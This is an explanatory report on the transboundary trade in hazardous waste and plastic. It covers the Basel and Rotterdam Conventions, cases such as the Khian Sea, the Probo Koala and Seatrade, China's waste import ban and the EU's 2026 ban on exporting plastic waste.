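Independent inspectors could approve individual plants instead, much as OECD governments can clear a plant in advance. Exporters could pay for the inspections. Approving plants individually would keep more of the useful trade, but it requires inspectors whom both governments trust, and a plant that passes one year may be badly run the next. In 1988 a Dutch company, Zatec, promised lined and drained landfills in three African countries and said it would take no contracts until the sites were ready. An official with no laboratory would have had little way to tell whether the promise was genuine.

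### The people who live near the waste

Even a well-informed, honest government may agree to a risk that falls on people who have no say. Mandala Projects cites a press report from April 1988 that Benin's government chose the Abomey region for foreign waste because it was a centre of opposition. This is only a press claim, but it shows why a national government's consent can give the people next to the site very little protection.

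Governments of rich countries also try to send waste to communities that have not consented. When the waste from Koko came back, the Italian government tried to land one of the two ships at Manfredonia, a town that a chemical company had already polluted badly. Residents went on strike from late September to early November 1988, closing businesses and schools, and the ship docked at Taranto the following April. The residents could force the government to change its plan, whereas the people of Koko needed a scandal in the international press. Political voice may matter more here than national income, and Article 4A does not address it.

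The ban also depends on where the waste comes from, although waste from another developing country is just as harmful to the people who live beside it. For those shipments, the importing government's consent is still enough. Kellenberg and Levinson (2013), in *Waste of Effort?*, counted about 211 million tons of waste moving between countries outside Annex VII from 1988 to 2008, against 456 million tons from Annex VII countries to the rest. Trade among the poorer group made up very roughly a fifth of the growth in all waste trade over the period. As more of the world's waste comes from outside the OECD, the ban will cover a smaller share of the shipments that worried its supporters.

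### Did ratifying the ban reduce the trade?

The economists Kellenberg and Levinson examined whether Basel and the ban had changed waste shipments at all, in a working paper that became a journal article in 2014. They used United Nations trade statistics for 124 countries and added up 60 customs categories with descriptions such as waste, scrap, slag or ash. This gave them 46,149 observations, each covering one country's shipments to another in a single year.

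They began with a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. In a simple version, shipments from Annex VII countries to the rest were about a third lower when the exporter had ratified the ban. Countries whose waste exports were already falling may have been more willing to ratify, so the researchers then compared each pair of countries with itself before and after ratification, while allowing for anything else that changed in either country that year. The estimated reduction fell to about 15 per cent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They also checked whether exporters were sending waste through rich countries that had not ratified, and found no sign of it.

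Kellenberg and Levinson did find one effect when they kept only the 20 categories that best matched Basel's hazardous list. Shipments from Annex VII countries were 44 per cent lower if the importing country had ratified the amendment. Since the amendment puts no duties on importers, these countries had probably tightened their own import rules at about the same time, which Kellenberg and Levinson point out a country could do without a treaty. If those rules explain the drop, the importing state's own refusal did more than the exporter's promise. That gives the consent model some support, though it rests on a single result.

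The study is weaker evidence against the ban than its title suggests. Its data end in 2008, eleven years before the ban became binding under the treaty, so the study tests the effects of ratification and any national laws that came with it. The customs categories are also a rough measure of hazardous waste. A crushed car counts as scrap metal whether or not someone has drained the oil, and the 60-category measure correlated at only about 0.5 with the figures that governments reported under Basel. A large trade in clean scrap could hide a fall in toxic waste. The analysis also leaves out pairs of countries in years when they traded no waste, so if ratification ended a trade completely, the model would not have counted it as a reduction.

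A later study, *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements* (Deltas and Thakur 2023), examines both why countries join Basel and what they trade. The two questions are hard to separate because Basel's ban on trade with non-parties gives a country with a waste industry a reason to join.

Customs figures also depend on what exporters declare. Raffaeli declared the drums at Koko as building material, so this kind of data would not have recorded them as waste.

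## Waste relabelled as products, ships or second-hand goods

The Basel Convention lets an importing state refuse waste but not ordinary goods, and the exporter is usually the first to classify a cargo. If the exporter declares it a product, the importing government gets no notice and no chance to refuse. Raffaeli lied about the drums he sent to Koko. Other cases are harder to classify, because one person's waste can be a useful product to somebody else.

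The convention defines waste as substances or objects that people dispose of, intend to dispose of, or must dispose of under national law, and it counts recycling as disposal. An object's contents help determine whether it is hazardous, but not whether it is waste. A fridge going to a shop contains the same coolant as an identical fridge going to a scrapyard. A customs officer can test the coolant but can only guess whether the owner intends to sell the fridge or scrap it.

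The importing state can reject the exporter's label, and waste that arrives without consent is illegal traffic however it is labelled. But officials have to discover the waste before they can act, and by then it has often landed.

### Ash landed as fertiliser

In 1986 the cargo ship Khian Sea left Philadelphia with about 14,000 tons of ash from the city's rubbish incinerators, which also produced the ash that went to Guinea. The Bahamas turned the ship away, and it spent more than a year looking for another place to unload. Haiti's commerce department then issued a permit to import fertiliser, and around the start of 1988 the crew began unloading the ash at Gonaïves.

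When the Haitian government learned what the cargo was, it ordered the crew to take the ash back. The ship left roughly 4,000 tons behind. The crew dumped the rest at sea, and the ship, which had changed its name twice, reached Singapore empty late that year. The ash in Haiti stayed there until 2000.

Haiti had agreed to an import, but the permit was for a different product. The Basel Convention, concluded the following year, makes this label harder to use. It lists residues from burning household rubbish among its "other wastes", and spreading waste on land to benefit agriculture among its disposal operations. An exporter would therefore need consent even if the ash improved the soil. But this protection depends on the negotiators having named the material, and neither Haiti nor the United States has joined the convention.

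### Chemical waste handled as ship's slops

The commodity trader Trafigura washed a cheap, sulphurous petroleum product with caustic soda on board the tanker Probo Koala. In July 2006 the residues were offered to a treatment company in Amsterdam as slops, the oily water left from cleaning tanks. The company tested the waste because of its smell, then asked for a much higher price. Trafigura declined, and the Dutch authorities let the company pump the waste back on board and let the ship leave.

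In August a newly licensed firm in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, charged far less to take the waste and dumped about 500 cubic metres of it at sites around the city. More than 100,000 people sought medical help. The Ivorian authorities attributed at least 15 deaths to the waste, but Trafigura has denied that the waste could have caused deaths or serious injuries.

The label mattered because the Basel Convention excludes waste from a ship's normal operations if another treaty covers its discharge. Tank washings normally come under MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Chemical processing of a cargo hardly seems part of a ship's normal operations, and in 2010 a Dutch court fined Trafigura €1 million for exporting the waste illegally and concealing how dangerous it was. The authorities in Amsterdam had let the ship leave despite a warning, and the ruling came four years after the waste was dumped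 in Abidjan.

### The Clemenceau

On 31 December 2005, France sent the retired aircraft carrier Clemenceau under tow from Toulon to be broken up at Alang, a beach in western India. The ship contained a large amount of asbestos, though how much was disputed. The French government argued that the carrier was war material and so fell outside the rules on waste. A Paris court declined to stop the transfer, but India's Supreme Court kept the ship out of Indian waters while experts examined the case.

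On 15 February 2006 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, suspended the export. It held that war material could also be waste and found serious doubt about the transfer's legality under European rules. President Chirac ordered the ship home the same day, and a yard in Hartlepool, England, later dismantled it.

This case was relatively easy because the carrier had to be towed, its destination was publicly known, and its owner was a government that campaigners could sue in its own courts.

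### Merchant ships that are also waste

A merchant ship can sail to the scrapyard under its own power, with valid certificates and a paying cargo. In 2004 the parties to the Basel Convention accepted that a ship may become waste under the convention while remaining a ship under other international rules. Shipowners dislike this double status. The *Ship Recycling Alliance non-paper*, from a group set up by the shipowners' association BIMCO, argues that nobody treats a working lorry or aircraft as waste because its owner plans to scrap it soon. The comparison has some force, but a lorry going to a local breaker doesn't usually carry asbestos into another country.

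A ship's exporting state is the one whose port it leaves on its last voyage, and that state may have no other connection with the owner. If the owner announces the decision to scrap the ship only once it is at sea, the port authorities have received no notice and can no longer hold it.

Selling a ship through an intermediary makes it harder to trace who decided to scrap it. A cash buyer buys the ship and resells it to a breaking yard, so the original owner can say that it sold a working vessel and somebody else chose to scrap it. Cash buyers often re-register ships in St Kitts and Nevis, Comoros, Tuvalu or Mongolia weeks before they reach the yard, according to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *The Hong Kong Convention provides no roadmap for sustainable ship recycling*. A new flag does not change where the voyage began, so it should not change the exporting state under Basel. But it adds another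 company and registry between the inspectors and the original owner. It can also take the ship outside rules that depend on the flag, such as the EU's requirement that EU-flagged ships go to yards it has approved.

Owners have a strong financial reason to use this route. In 2018 South Asian yards paid around $450 per tonne of a ship's unladen weight, about twice the Chinese price, according to The Maritime Executive's *Seatrade Found Liable for Shipbreaking Practices*. For an 8,000-tonne ship, the difference is about $1.8 million.

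### What the Seatrade court decided

The Dutch shipping group Seatrade sent four refrigerated cargo ships, all built in 1984, on their last voyages from Rotterdam and Hamburg in April and May 2012. One ended up on a beach in India, one in Bangladesh and two in Turkey. Prosecutors charged the group under the EU's waste shipment regulation, which implements the Basel Convention and already banned exports of hazardous waste to countries outside the OECD system.

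The defence argued that the four ships were not waste. The group had modernised them in 2009, they held all their certificates, and three carried cargo on the final voyage. If a ship did become waste, the defence said, this happened when the owner signed the recycling contract, transferred ownership or delivered the ship to the yard. On any of those dates, the four ships were already outside the area the regulation covered.

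The Rotterdam District Court (2018) instead based its judgment on what the owner intended when each ship left port. Internal emails made that intention unusually clear. Seatrade had decided on 8 March 2012 to scrap the ships. Managers then stopped repairs and planned to remove spare parts, and captains told harbour pilots that the ships were going for scrap. The court found no sign that anybody had considered another use for them after the end of March. It concluded that the ships were waste on departure, and hazardous waste because of their asbestos and refrigerants. It did not matter that three of the four ships went elsewhere, because the group had planned at departure to send them all to India.

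The emails also show how an intermediary and a new flag could have hidden the export. One employee asked whether staying off a campaigners' "name and shame list" was worth about $350,000 across five ships, which would be sold in the Persian Gulf instead of delivered to India. Another estimated that changing flag and setting up new companies would cost at least €20,000 a ship. For the ship that went to India, the group sold the shares in the company that owned it, and a manager told the captain that the change was only paperwork and the crew would stay on board. The court held that the illegal shipment had begun before the shares were sold.

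The Rotterdam District Court fined six companies and two directors, and barred the directors from working in shipping for a year. According to its *Sentences for the illegal transfer of ships to India*, the court imposed no prison sentences, partly because this was the first criminal prosecution of its kind.

An appeal court overturned the judgment on 30 June 2020 because of a defect in the lower court's composition, unrelated to whether the ships were waste. Seatrade settled in 2024 for €5.65 million, including €3 million that prosecutors said a shipowner had earned from the shipments, according to SWZ Maritime's *Seatrade settles in shipbreaking case* (2024). Its management acknowledged breaking the EU rules. The lower court's reasoning is therefore persuasive but has little authority as precedent.

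It is also hard to apply. The judges recognised that an owner can avoid the regulation by revealing its intention only after the ship has left the area. Prosecutors won at first because Seatrade's staff had written everything down, and a more careful owner would leave much less evidence. Enforcement has continued, though. Økokrim, Norway's economic and environmental crime authority, describes a fine it issued in 2024 in *Norwegian company fined for beaching two ships*. Its investigators concluded that the company knew the rules and chose India partly for profit.

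### The Hong Kong Convention

In 2004 the Basel parties accepted that a ship could be waste. They also asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, to consider mandatory rules with "an equivalent level of control". The IMO adopted the Hong Kong Convention in 2009, and it took effect on 26 June 2025.

The new treaty regulates a ship through its flag state instead of the state of its last port. Each ship carries an inventory of its hazardous materials. The state where the breaking yard is located licenses the yard and reviews a recycling plan for each ship. The flag state then certifies the ship as ready for recycling. The ship can keep trading for up to three months under that certificate, and port inspectors can check its papers.

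BIMCO Ship Recycling Alliance claims that this procedure strengthens prior informed consent. In one respect it is weaker, because the yard's government may choose tacit approval, under which a plan counts as approved if officials don't object within 14 days of acknowledging it. The treaty also has no equivalent of the Ban Amendment, so a French owner could send a ship to a licensed yard in Bangladesh. It exempts warships, so it would not have covered the Clemenceau.

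The flag is a poor basis for control because, as the Seatrade estimate suggests, owners can change it cheaply. An owner can also choose a convenient last port, but the ship has to sail there. But Basel's protection has often not been applied in practice. According to the shipowners' document, most exporting and importing countries did not even try to enforce the consent procedure for ships in the early years. A port state that did enforce it might have to hold a ship for weeks or months while it waited for replies. The Hong Kong Convention at least gives the job to port inspectors who already board ships.

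The Basel and Hong Kong Conventions can contradict each other. Suppose Japan certifies a Japanese ship for recycling at a licensed yard in India, and the ship calls at a port in Chile on the way. Chile is an OECD member and has accepted the Basel Convention's Ban Amendment, so it could detain the ship for an export that the Hong Kong Convention allows.

### The June 2026 dispute

At the Open-ended Working Group's meeting in June 2026, governments argued over which treaty should govern. Norway and Japan wanted the Basel parties to adopt the IMO's guidance on how the treaties fit together, without the changes Basel's secretariat had proposed. India, which has many of the yards, agreed, calling the changes duplicative. Most other countries preferred the secretariat's version, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 24 June 2026* (2026).

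The legal argument was about whether the Hong Kong Convention is environmentally sound enough to count as a separate agreement under Basel's Article 11. Japan said it was, while the EU thought it was too early to say so. The United States opposed any ruling on what counts as an Article 11 agreement because such a ruling could reopen existing agreements, including the OECD decision that American companies rely on.

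Shipowners want the Hong Kong Convention to cover the ship's movement and recycling, and Basel to cover the waste that leaves the yard. BIMCO's *What's happening in ship recycling?* (2026) describes this division as a way to make the treaties complementary. But Basel would then apply only once the ship's asbestos was already in the importing country, so its government could no longer use Basel to keep the asbestos out.

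Campaigners want Basel to keep applying in full. They object that the Hong Kong Convention permits beaching, in which workers break up ships on tidal mudflats where oil and toxic paint can wash into the sea. NGO Shipbreaking Platform says a 2024 explosion killed seven workers at a Bangladeshi yard already certified as compliant with the treaty. It also argues that Bangladesh has no capacity to manage the toxic materials from the ships it receives, although the shipowners' document says facilities are on the way. The UN's special rapporteur on toxics and human rights and the International Ship Recycling Association, a trade body, agreed with the campaigners that the treaty gives less protection than Basel.

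The two sides also disagree about what happened in 2011. Basel Action Network told the meeting that the parties had declined to treat the Hong Kong Convention as an Article 11 agreement. BIMCO's *Current status on ship recycling* says that the parties "almost agreed" that the treaties were equivalent.

The working group did not settle the matter. It invited comments by 30 October 2026 and recommended that the next conference examine the relationship further, without lowering environmental protection under either treaty. BIMCO's *Basel OEWG outcome brings ship recycling clarity closer* (2026) claims that the parties "did not support" applying both treaties to old ships, but the decision, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin summarises it, does not go that far.

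### Used electronics and repair

Exporters of old electronics usually label them "second-hand" or "for repair", and the label is often accurate. Repairers in West Africa and South Asia make a living from computers and televisions that people in richer countries have thrown out. But a container can hold working sets at the door and broken ones behind them, and even an honest exporter may not know which machines a repairer can fix.

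In 2015 the Basel parties adopted interim guidelines on telling used equipment from waste. The most disputed passage allows broken equipment to travel as non-waste if the exporter has a contract and other documents showing that it is going for repair. Under EU law, exporters of used equipment must similarly show that each item works, with some exceptions for repair. Some shipments fail such tests, and in 2014 an English court jailed an exporter for sixteen months after the Environment Agency intercepted containers of electrical waste bound for Africa.

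The guidelines remain unfinished. By June 2026 the experts working on them had received only two comments from parties, and the EU suggested further work was not a priority for now. The working group asked governments to try out the guidelines and report by 30 September, so the experts could update them for the 2027 conference.

### What the e-waste amendments changed

Until 2025, electronic waste generally needed consent under Basel only if it was hazardous. An exporter could therefore admit that a load was waste and still avoid the procedure by calling it non-hazardous. The parties closed this gap with amendments adopted in June 2022, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Both hazardous electronic waste (code A1181) and non-hazardous electronic waste (code Y49) now need consent.

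The amendments do not cover equipment that is not waste. They may make exporters more likely to label waste as equipment for repair, because calling it non-hazardous no longer avoids the need for consent. In June 2026, Guinea complained about unusable electronics from old vehicles arriving in Africa and wanted those shipments to require consent. Mexico worried that governments would interpret the rules differently for equipment that still works.

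Governments also disagree about what counts as electronic waste after shredding. In *Discussions at the Upcoming Basel Convention Open-Ended Working Group*, ReMA, an American recyclers' association, objects to one government's decision to treat Zorba, a mix of metals from shredded cars, as electronic waste because it may contain bits of circuit board or wire. Recyclers would like a contamination threshold below which a load would count as ordinary scrap. Basel Action Network objected to draft guidance suggesting that a 10 per cent rate was acceptable, because the treaty's lists contain no such figure.

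Requiring consent for used goods as well as waste could close the remaining gap, but it could also harm the people it is meant to protect. The parties are having a similar argument about clothing. The African Group wants consent to cover used textiles because shipments of second-hand clothes include damaged, unwearable ones. Traders from Ghana and Kenya oppose this, and the Kenyan association says the trade employs two million people. A narrower rule requiring exporters to test electronics and document the results would restrict less of the useful trade, but someone would still have to open the containers to check what was inside.

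Recyclers complain mainly that the wider consent requirement causes delays. In November 2022, before the amendments took effect, European recycling associations called the procedure "long and burdensome". Their members reported that sending waste to a pre-approved plant, which should be quicker, involved almost as much paperwork and cost as sending it anywhere else. In June 2026 the Bureau of International Recycling said the amendments had also disrupted some shipments of other scrap.

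These complaints come from companies that would profit from lighter rules, but governments also report slow and missing replies. Delays also give exporters a reason to mislabel waste. A recycler that correctly declares a container of old circuit boards may wait months for an answer, while a competitor that labels its load "used computers" can ship it the same week.

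## China's waste import ban and the Basel plastic amendments

A government that can't inspect every container can refuse a whole category of waste. China did this in 2017, when it was the world's largest buyer of plastic waste. In 2019 the Basel parties instead extended the consent procedure to mixed and dirty plastic, which let every importing state refuse shipments case by case.

### China closes its market

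China announced its ban through the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members notify one another of certain new trade restrictions. The notice of 18 July, *G/TBT/N/CHN/1211* (2017), listed 24 kinds of solid waste that China would stop importing by the end of that year. They included household plastic, unsorted paper, textile scraps and vanadium slag, a residue from metal processing. Chinese authorities had found "large amounts of dirty wastes or even hazardous wastes" in cargo meant for use as raw material. China treated the matter as urgent and gave other governments two days to comment.

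In March 2018 China cut the contamination it would accept in most of the scrap it still allowed in to 0.5 per cent, which left little room for food residue or badly sorted bottles. Two entries in the WTO's register of trade restrictions, *China #160 (v.1)* (2019) and *China #161 (v.1)* (2019), record further bans from the end of 2018 and the end of 2019. On 1 January 2021 China stopped importing solid waste altogether. Its waste imports had already fallen from 42 million tonnes in 2017 to 13 million in 2019, according to *The Impact of a Raw Material Import Ban on Vertical Outward FDI* (2025).

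Basel's consent procedure did not cover most sorted plastic scrap at the time, so exporting governments had no treaty duty to stop shipments, and Chinese customs had to enforce the ban. A ban is easier for customs officers to enforce than a contamination limit because they only have to recognise the material, but it also turns away clean loads that local factories want. *The waste ban in China* cites research that found that the ban left the country short of recycled plastic.

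### The forecast of 111 million tonnes

In *The Chinese import ban and its impact on global plastic waste trade*, Brooks, Wang and Jambeck (2018) calculated from UN trade data that China had imported 106 million tonnes of plastic waste since 1992, or 45.1 per cent of all recorded imports. They estimated that the ban would displace 111 million tonnes by 2030, or about 8.5 million tonnes a year. China bought 7.3 million tonnes in 2016, according to the Reuters reporter Miles, so the estimate presumably assumed that Chinese demand would have kept growing.

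When China stopped buying plastic waste, other countries did not take everything it refused. World exports of plastic waste fell from 15.58 million tonnes in 2014 to 6.04 million in 2023, mostly after the ban, according to the OECD (2025). They fell from 12.4 million tonnes in 2017 to 6.3 million in 2022, according to another OECD summary. Exports would have stayed roughly the same if new buyers had fully replaced China.

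Part of the fall is probably an accounting effect, because trade statistics could count the same waste twice. Brooks and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the plastic waste Hong Kong imported in 2016 went straight on to mainland China. Even so, a large amount of waste seems to have stayed in the country that produced it. *Evaluating the Global Plastic Waste Management System* reports that Southeast Asia took most of the displaced waste. That may be true of the waste that exporters redirected, but it is hard to reconcile with the later totals for all displaced waste.

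The 111 million tonnes was an estimate of how much waste would lose its Chinese buyer, so none of this contradicts it. The estimate can't be checked exactly, because nobody knows how much China would have bought without the ban. The researchers passed on a warning from the recycling industry, quoted in Conversable Economist's *China Stops Importing Waste Plastic* (2018), that much of the waste would end up in landfill unless waste management changed. American waste companies did often bury or burn what households had sorted for recycling, according to *ContamiNet* (2019), a paper on detecting contamination in household waste.

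### The new destinations and their restrictions

The plastic waste that was still exported soon went to other countries. In the first half of 2018, nearly half of the plastic waste that the United States exported for recycling went to Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam. Indonesia became a net importer that year, and Turkey also imported more. By 2023 Malaysia was the world's largest destination for plastic waste, with 610,000 tonnes.

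Most of these governments soon tightened their own rules. Malaysia inspected containers at its ports and by January 2020 had sent 150 back to 13 countries. Indonesia limited imports of non-hazardous waste to 15 ports in 2021 and banned plastic waste imports in 2025 (Considine, 2026, *A lot of ‘recycled’ plastic is being burned overseas*). Thailand also introduced a ban in 2025. Turkey banned the most commonly traded plastic waste in July 2021 but lifted the ban within days, after its recyclers objected.

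In mid-2025 Malaysia began accepting plastic waste only from countries that have ratified the Basel Convention, a rule that excludes the United States. This goes further than Basel, whose rule against trading with non-parties doesn't apply to clean, sorted plastic. The ban on electronic waste that Malaysia reported in June 2026 is broader still. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it also covers transshipment, so a container of old circuit boards can't lawfully change ships in a Malaysian port on its way to another country.

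It is hard to tell how well such bans work. The EU recorded 215,000 tonnes of plastic waste going to Indonesia in 2025, the year of Indonesia's ban, though some of it may have arrived before the ban or under older permits. Considine warns that importing countries still have to deal with illegal shipments and waste paper that contains plastic. *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) describes exporters declaring prohibited plastic waste as legitimate goods.

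### Three entries for plastic waste

Norway proposed bringing more plastic under Basel, and the parties agreed in May 2019. The United States had no vote because it was not a party (Staub, 2019, *Basel changes may have 'bigger impact' than China ban*). The amendments took effect on 1 January 2021, less than two years later, whereas the Ban Amendment took 24 years to do so. They changed only the treaty's annexes, and such changes bind every party that does not object in time.

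The amendments divide plastic waste into hazardous waste (treaty code A3210), non-hazardous waste that still needs consent (Y48), and clean, sorted waste that can move without consent (B3011). *Basel Plastic Waste Amendments* (Carrilho, 2026) summarises these categories.

Suppose a recycler in Vietnam wants to buy a bale of used drinks bottles, made of PET plastic, from a sorting plant in Japan. The plant first checks whether the bale contains enough of a listed toxic substance to make it hazardous. It doesn't, so A3210 does not apply. To qualify for B3011, the bale must be going for environmentally sound recycling, consist almost entirely of one of the listed plastics, and be almost free of contamination and other waste. PET is on the list and the bottles are clean, so Basel does not require Vietnam's consent. If the buyer were an incinerator, the same bale would fall under Y48 and need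 consent, because B3011 covers only waste sent for recycling.

The plant also has a bale of mixed household packaging that contains plastic film, yoghurt pots, some PVC, food scraps and damp paper. This isn't hazardous either. B3011 allows a mixture of PET, polyethylene and polypropylene if the buyer will recycle each separately, but PVC is not on the list, and the food and paper count as contamination. The bale therefore falls under Y48 and can't leave until Vietnam agrees in writing.

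If the second bale also held enough pesticide residue to be hazardous, it would fall under A3210. It would still need consent, but an exporting country bound by the Ban Amendment could not send it to Vietnam even with consent. The ban does not cover Y48 waste, according to *Focus on the transboundary movements of wastes* (Secretariat of the Basel Convention, 2020).

Before 2021 Vietnam could have turned the mixed bale away at the port. Under the amendments, Japan must stop it from leaving, which helps a country with few inspectors. But the exporter still classifies the bale first, and the treaty sets no percentage for "almost free" of contamination. An exporter may count a bale with 2 per cent food residue as clean while the importing government counts it as mixed. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, lists B3011, the entry that contains the "almost free" wording, among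 the amendments' persistent problems in its *2026 EIA Submission to Basel Convention Secretariat* (2026).

Trade between OECD members follows different rules. The members could not agree on a common approach to non-hazardous plastic waste, so each decides which controls to apply and informs the OECD, according to PETnology's *OECD countries make partial progress updating rules on international shipping*.

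In June 2026 Switzerland and six developing countries proposed that the next Basel conference consider creating a working group on preventing plastic waste and protecting people from the trade in it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, the United States and three Gulf states objected that this was outside Basel's mandate and would prejudge the stalled talks on a separate plastics treaty. Many governments protested, but without consensus the proposal never reached detailed negotiation. The existing Basel working group that received the proposal asked only for a list of existing activities. An importing state that wants stricter rules soon will probably have to write its own.

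### Trade before and after 2021

The amendments seem to have affected trade much less than China's ban did. *Shift to intra-EU-OECD trade enhanced environmental benefits* (Li, Ward and colleagues, 2025) compared plastic waste trade among 21 countries in 2019–2020 and 2021–2022. The share traded among the EU and other OECD countries in the sample rose by 12 percentage points, to 71 per cent. The researchers estimated the resulting environmental gain at 2 per cent for climate and 5 per cent for energy. The pandemic disrupted shipping during this period, so the amendments may not explain all of the shift.

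The decline then partly reversed. OECD countries sent 1.69 million tonnes of plastic waste to non-OECD countries in 2023, 15 per cent more than in 2022. The EU's exports to non-OECD countries rose from about 39,000 tonnes a month in 2021 to 66,000 in May 2026, according to Basel Action Network's *Monthly Data* (2026). EU law has barred exports of mixed plastic to those countries since 2021, so all of the EU's exports should have been clean, sorted waste. Either the trade in clean plastic grew quickly or exporters were interpreting B3011 too loosely.

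Trade statistics can't show whether exported plastic waste was clean, because customs codes classify it by polymer and not by contamination. The OECD notes that the plastic waste its members reported under Basel for 2021 was small compared with the 5.2 million tonnes of exports in their customs data. Much of the trade therefore seems to have continued without a consent procedure, which is lawful if the waste was clean.

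### The EU's ban on plastic waste exports

The EU's new waste shipment regulation, adopted in April 2024, tightens these rules in stages. Since 21 May 2026, all exports of plastic waste from the EU, however clean, have needed consent, according to the European Commission's *New Waste Shipment Regulation and DIWASS platform go live* (2026). The ban on exports to non-OECD countries took effect on 21 November 2026, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Ausfuhrstopp für Plastikmüll aus der EU in viele Länder* (2026) confirmed that day.

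The EU's ban on exporting plastic waste to non-OECD countries affects about half of its trade in that waste. According to European Commission figures in Világgazdaság's *Mától tilos uniós műanyaghulladékot exportálni az OECD-n kívüli országokba* (2026), Malaysia received 276,000 tonnes in 2025, Indonesia 215,000 and Vietnam 137,000. Turkey received 510,000 tonnes, more than any other country, and can keep importing because it belongs to the OECD. Environmental groups expect it to receive some of the waste that can no longer go to Asia.

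Exports fell sharply even before the ban took effect. Basel Action Network reports that EU shipments to non-OECD countries dropped from an average of 61,700 tonnes a month in 2025 to 22,643 in July 2026. Shipments to Turkey fell from 42,790 tonnes a month to 1,145. The ban doesn't cover Turkey, so the new consent requirement is the more likely cause of the fall there. Turkey may not have refused the waste, since exporters may have been waiting for replies or still preparing their notices. A later update put the monthly figure at about 5,000 tonnes, and a few months of data can't show whether the fall will last.

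Under the November ban, a non-OECD government can't choose to accept European plastic waste, however good its recycling plants are. From 21 May 2029, it can apply to resume imports, but must then satisfy the European Commission that it can manage the waste.

From May 2027, the EU will export non-hazardous waste other than plastic to a non-OECD country only if that country has asked to receive it and shown that it can treat it properly. A draft list in September 2026 named 32 such countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, according to Gândul's *UE interzice din noiembrie exporturile de deșeuri din plastic către țările non-OCDE* (2026). Malaysia may therefore be able to accept Europe's waste paper but not its plastic. The importing state must still agree, but the EU also checks whether that agreement is a sound basis for the trade. Also from May 2027, independent auditors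 must approve the plants that receive the waste.

### Whether refusal reduced the harm or moved it

China's ban reduced pollution in China. In a study of 126 countries, Gao, Li and Qin take this as given and examine where the waste went and how it affected the places that received it.

Some of the harm moved to Indonesia, where people openly burn about 48 per cent of the country's plastic waste. Considine and a colleague used satellite data and ship tracking to follow plastic waste into the country, and compared air quality in 2018–2019 with a forecast based on 2012–2017. Fine-particle pollution at large open dumps was on average 3.3 per cent higher than forecast, which they associate with a 3.5 per cent higher risk of death from lower respiratory infections. The result depends on how well the forecast accounted for other sources of smoke, but the timing of the increase is consistent with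 China's ban.

Waste that stayed in rich countries probably did less damage to people nearby, since a managed landfill is much safer to live beside than a burning dump. Keeping it there may have been worse for the climate, because factories that can't get recycled plastic make more new plastic from oil. One study estimated that the Chinese ban raised global emissions by about 4.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for this reason. *Traded Plastic, Traded Impacts?* (Li, Ward and colleagues, 2024) reviewed that work, examined trade among 18 countries in 2022, and concluded that the trade did less environmental damage than treating the same waste at home in the usual mix of ways.

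That conclusion relies heavily on Li and colleagues' reasoning that importers, who pay for plastic waste, must recycle enough of it to cover their costs. This is sensible, but an importer could also profit from recycling only the best bottles and burn the rest. A worldwide total can also improve while the people beside one Indonesian dump become worse off, and a government deciding whether to refuse waste is responsible mainly for those people.

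China's refusal therefore seems to have reduced some of the harm and moved some of it elsewhere. It reduced the trade as much as it did because no other country could buy on the same scale. If Vietnam alone refused a shipment, the waste and most of its harm would probably go to another country. This is less likely when several importing states refuse at about the same time, as Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia began to do in 2025, because exporters then have fewer places to send the waste.

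## The Rotterdam Convention: standing decisions on listed chemicals

China had to enforce its waste ban at its own ports, because exporting governments had no treaty duty to help. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a government that doesn't want a listed pesticide publishes its refusal, and every exporting party must then stop its companies from exporting it there. The importing government makes one decision for each chemical, whereas Basel ordinarily requires one for each shipment.

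A standing decision is less precise, however, because officials who consent to a pesticide don't learn from the procedure who will buy it or whether the workers who spray it have gloves. They can attach conditions and can change their answer at any time.

The treaty now has 167 parties and lists more than 50 chemicals, most of them pesticides. It applies only to trade between parties (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*, 2004), so it places no duties on exporters in the United States, which is not a party. It does not cover waste, medicines, food or radioactive materials.

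### How carbosulfan reached the list

The EU withdrew the insecticide carbosulfan from the market in 2007, largely because nobody had shown that it was safe enough. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 June 2007 concerning the non-inclusion of carbosulfan* (2007), it breaks down into hazardous substances that might reach consumers or groundwater, and the commercial product contained a carcinogenic impurity at worrying levels. The company defending carbosulfan had not supplied enough data to settle these concerns, or to assess the risks to the people who apply it and to birds, bees and other wildlife.

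A national ban can start the international procedure. A party that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment must notify the treaty's secretariat within 90 days of the measure taking effect. A listing requires valid notifications from at least two of the treaty's seven regions. For carbosulfan, these came from the EU and eight African states: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Chad, the Gambia, Mauritania, Niger, Senegal and Togo.

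The Chemical Review Committee, a group of government-designated experts, then checks the notifications. It asks whether each ban was based on a risk evaluation that used recognised scientific methods and considered conditions in the country that imposed it. It also considers whether the ban would significantly reduce the risk, whether the reasons for it apply elsewhere, and whether countries still trade the chemical. Deliberate misuse alone is not a sufficient reason to list a chemical. The committee concluded that both carbosulfan notifications met the criteria.

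Many notifications fail because the government did not evaluate the risk under local conditions. Bosnia and Herzegovina banned the insecticide diazinon to bring its law into line with the EU's, so its ban did not count towards a listing, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2025* (2025). At the same meeting, the committee set aside Costa Rica's notification for chlorothalonil, a fungicide whose breakdown products had been found in the country's water. Requiring local evaluations gives some assurance that a chemical is dangerous in more than one setting. But countries with few laboratories, which most need the treaty's help, have the most difficulty meeting this requirement.

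The committee recommended listing carbosulfan in 2015, Pesticides News reported. Workers on large farms in Georgia were using it more than any other pesticide, according to preliminary results from a study described in the same article. In September 2016 the committee approved a decision guidance document, IISD reported. The document draws on the national notifications, which cover the chemical's properties, uses and hazards and the reasons for each ban. It goes to every party, so a government with no toxicologists can at least start from another government's evaluation.

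The full conference of the parties makes the final decision, and it failed to agree on carbosulfan in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2023. Only two countries objected in 2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023). No country objected in May 2025, and the listing took effect on 22 October 2025, eighteen years after the EU's decision.

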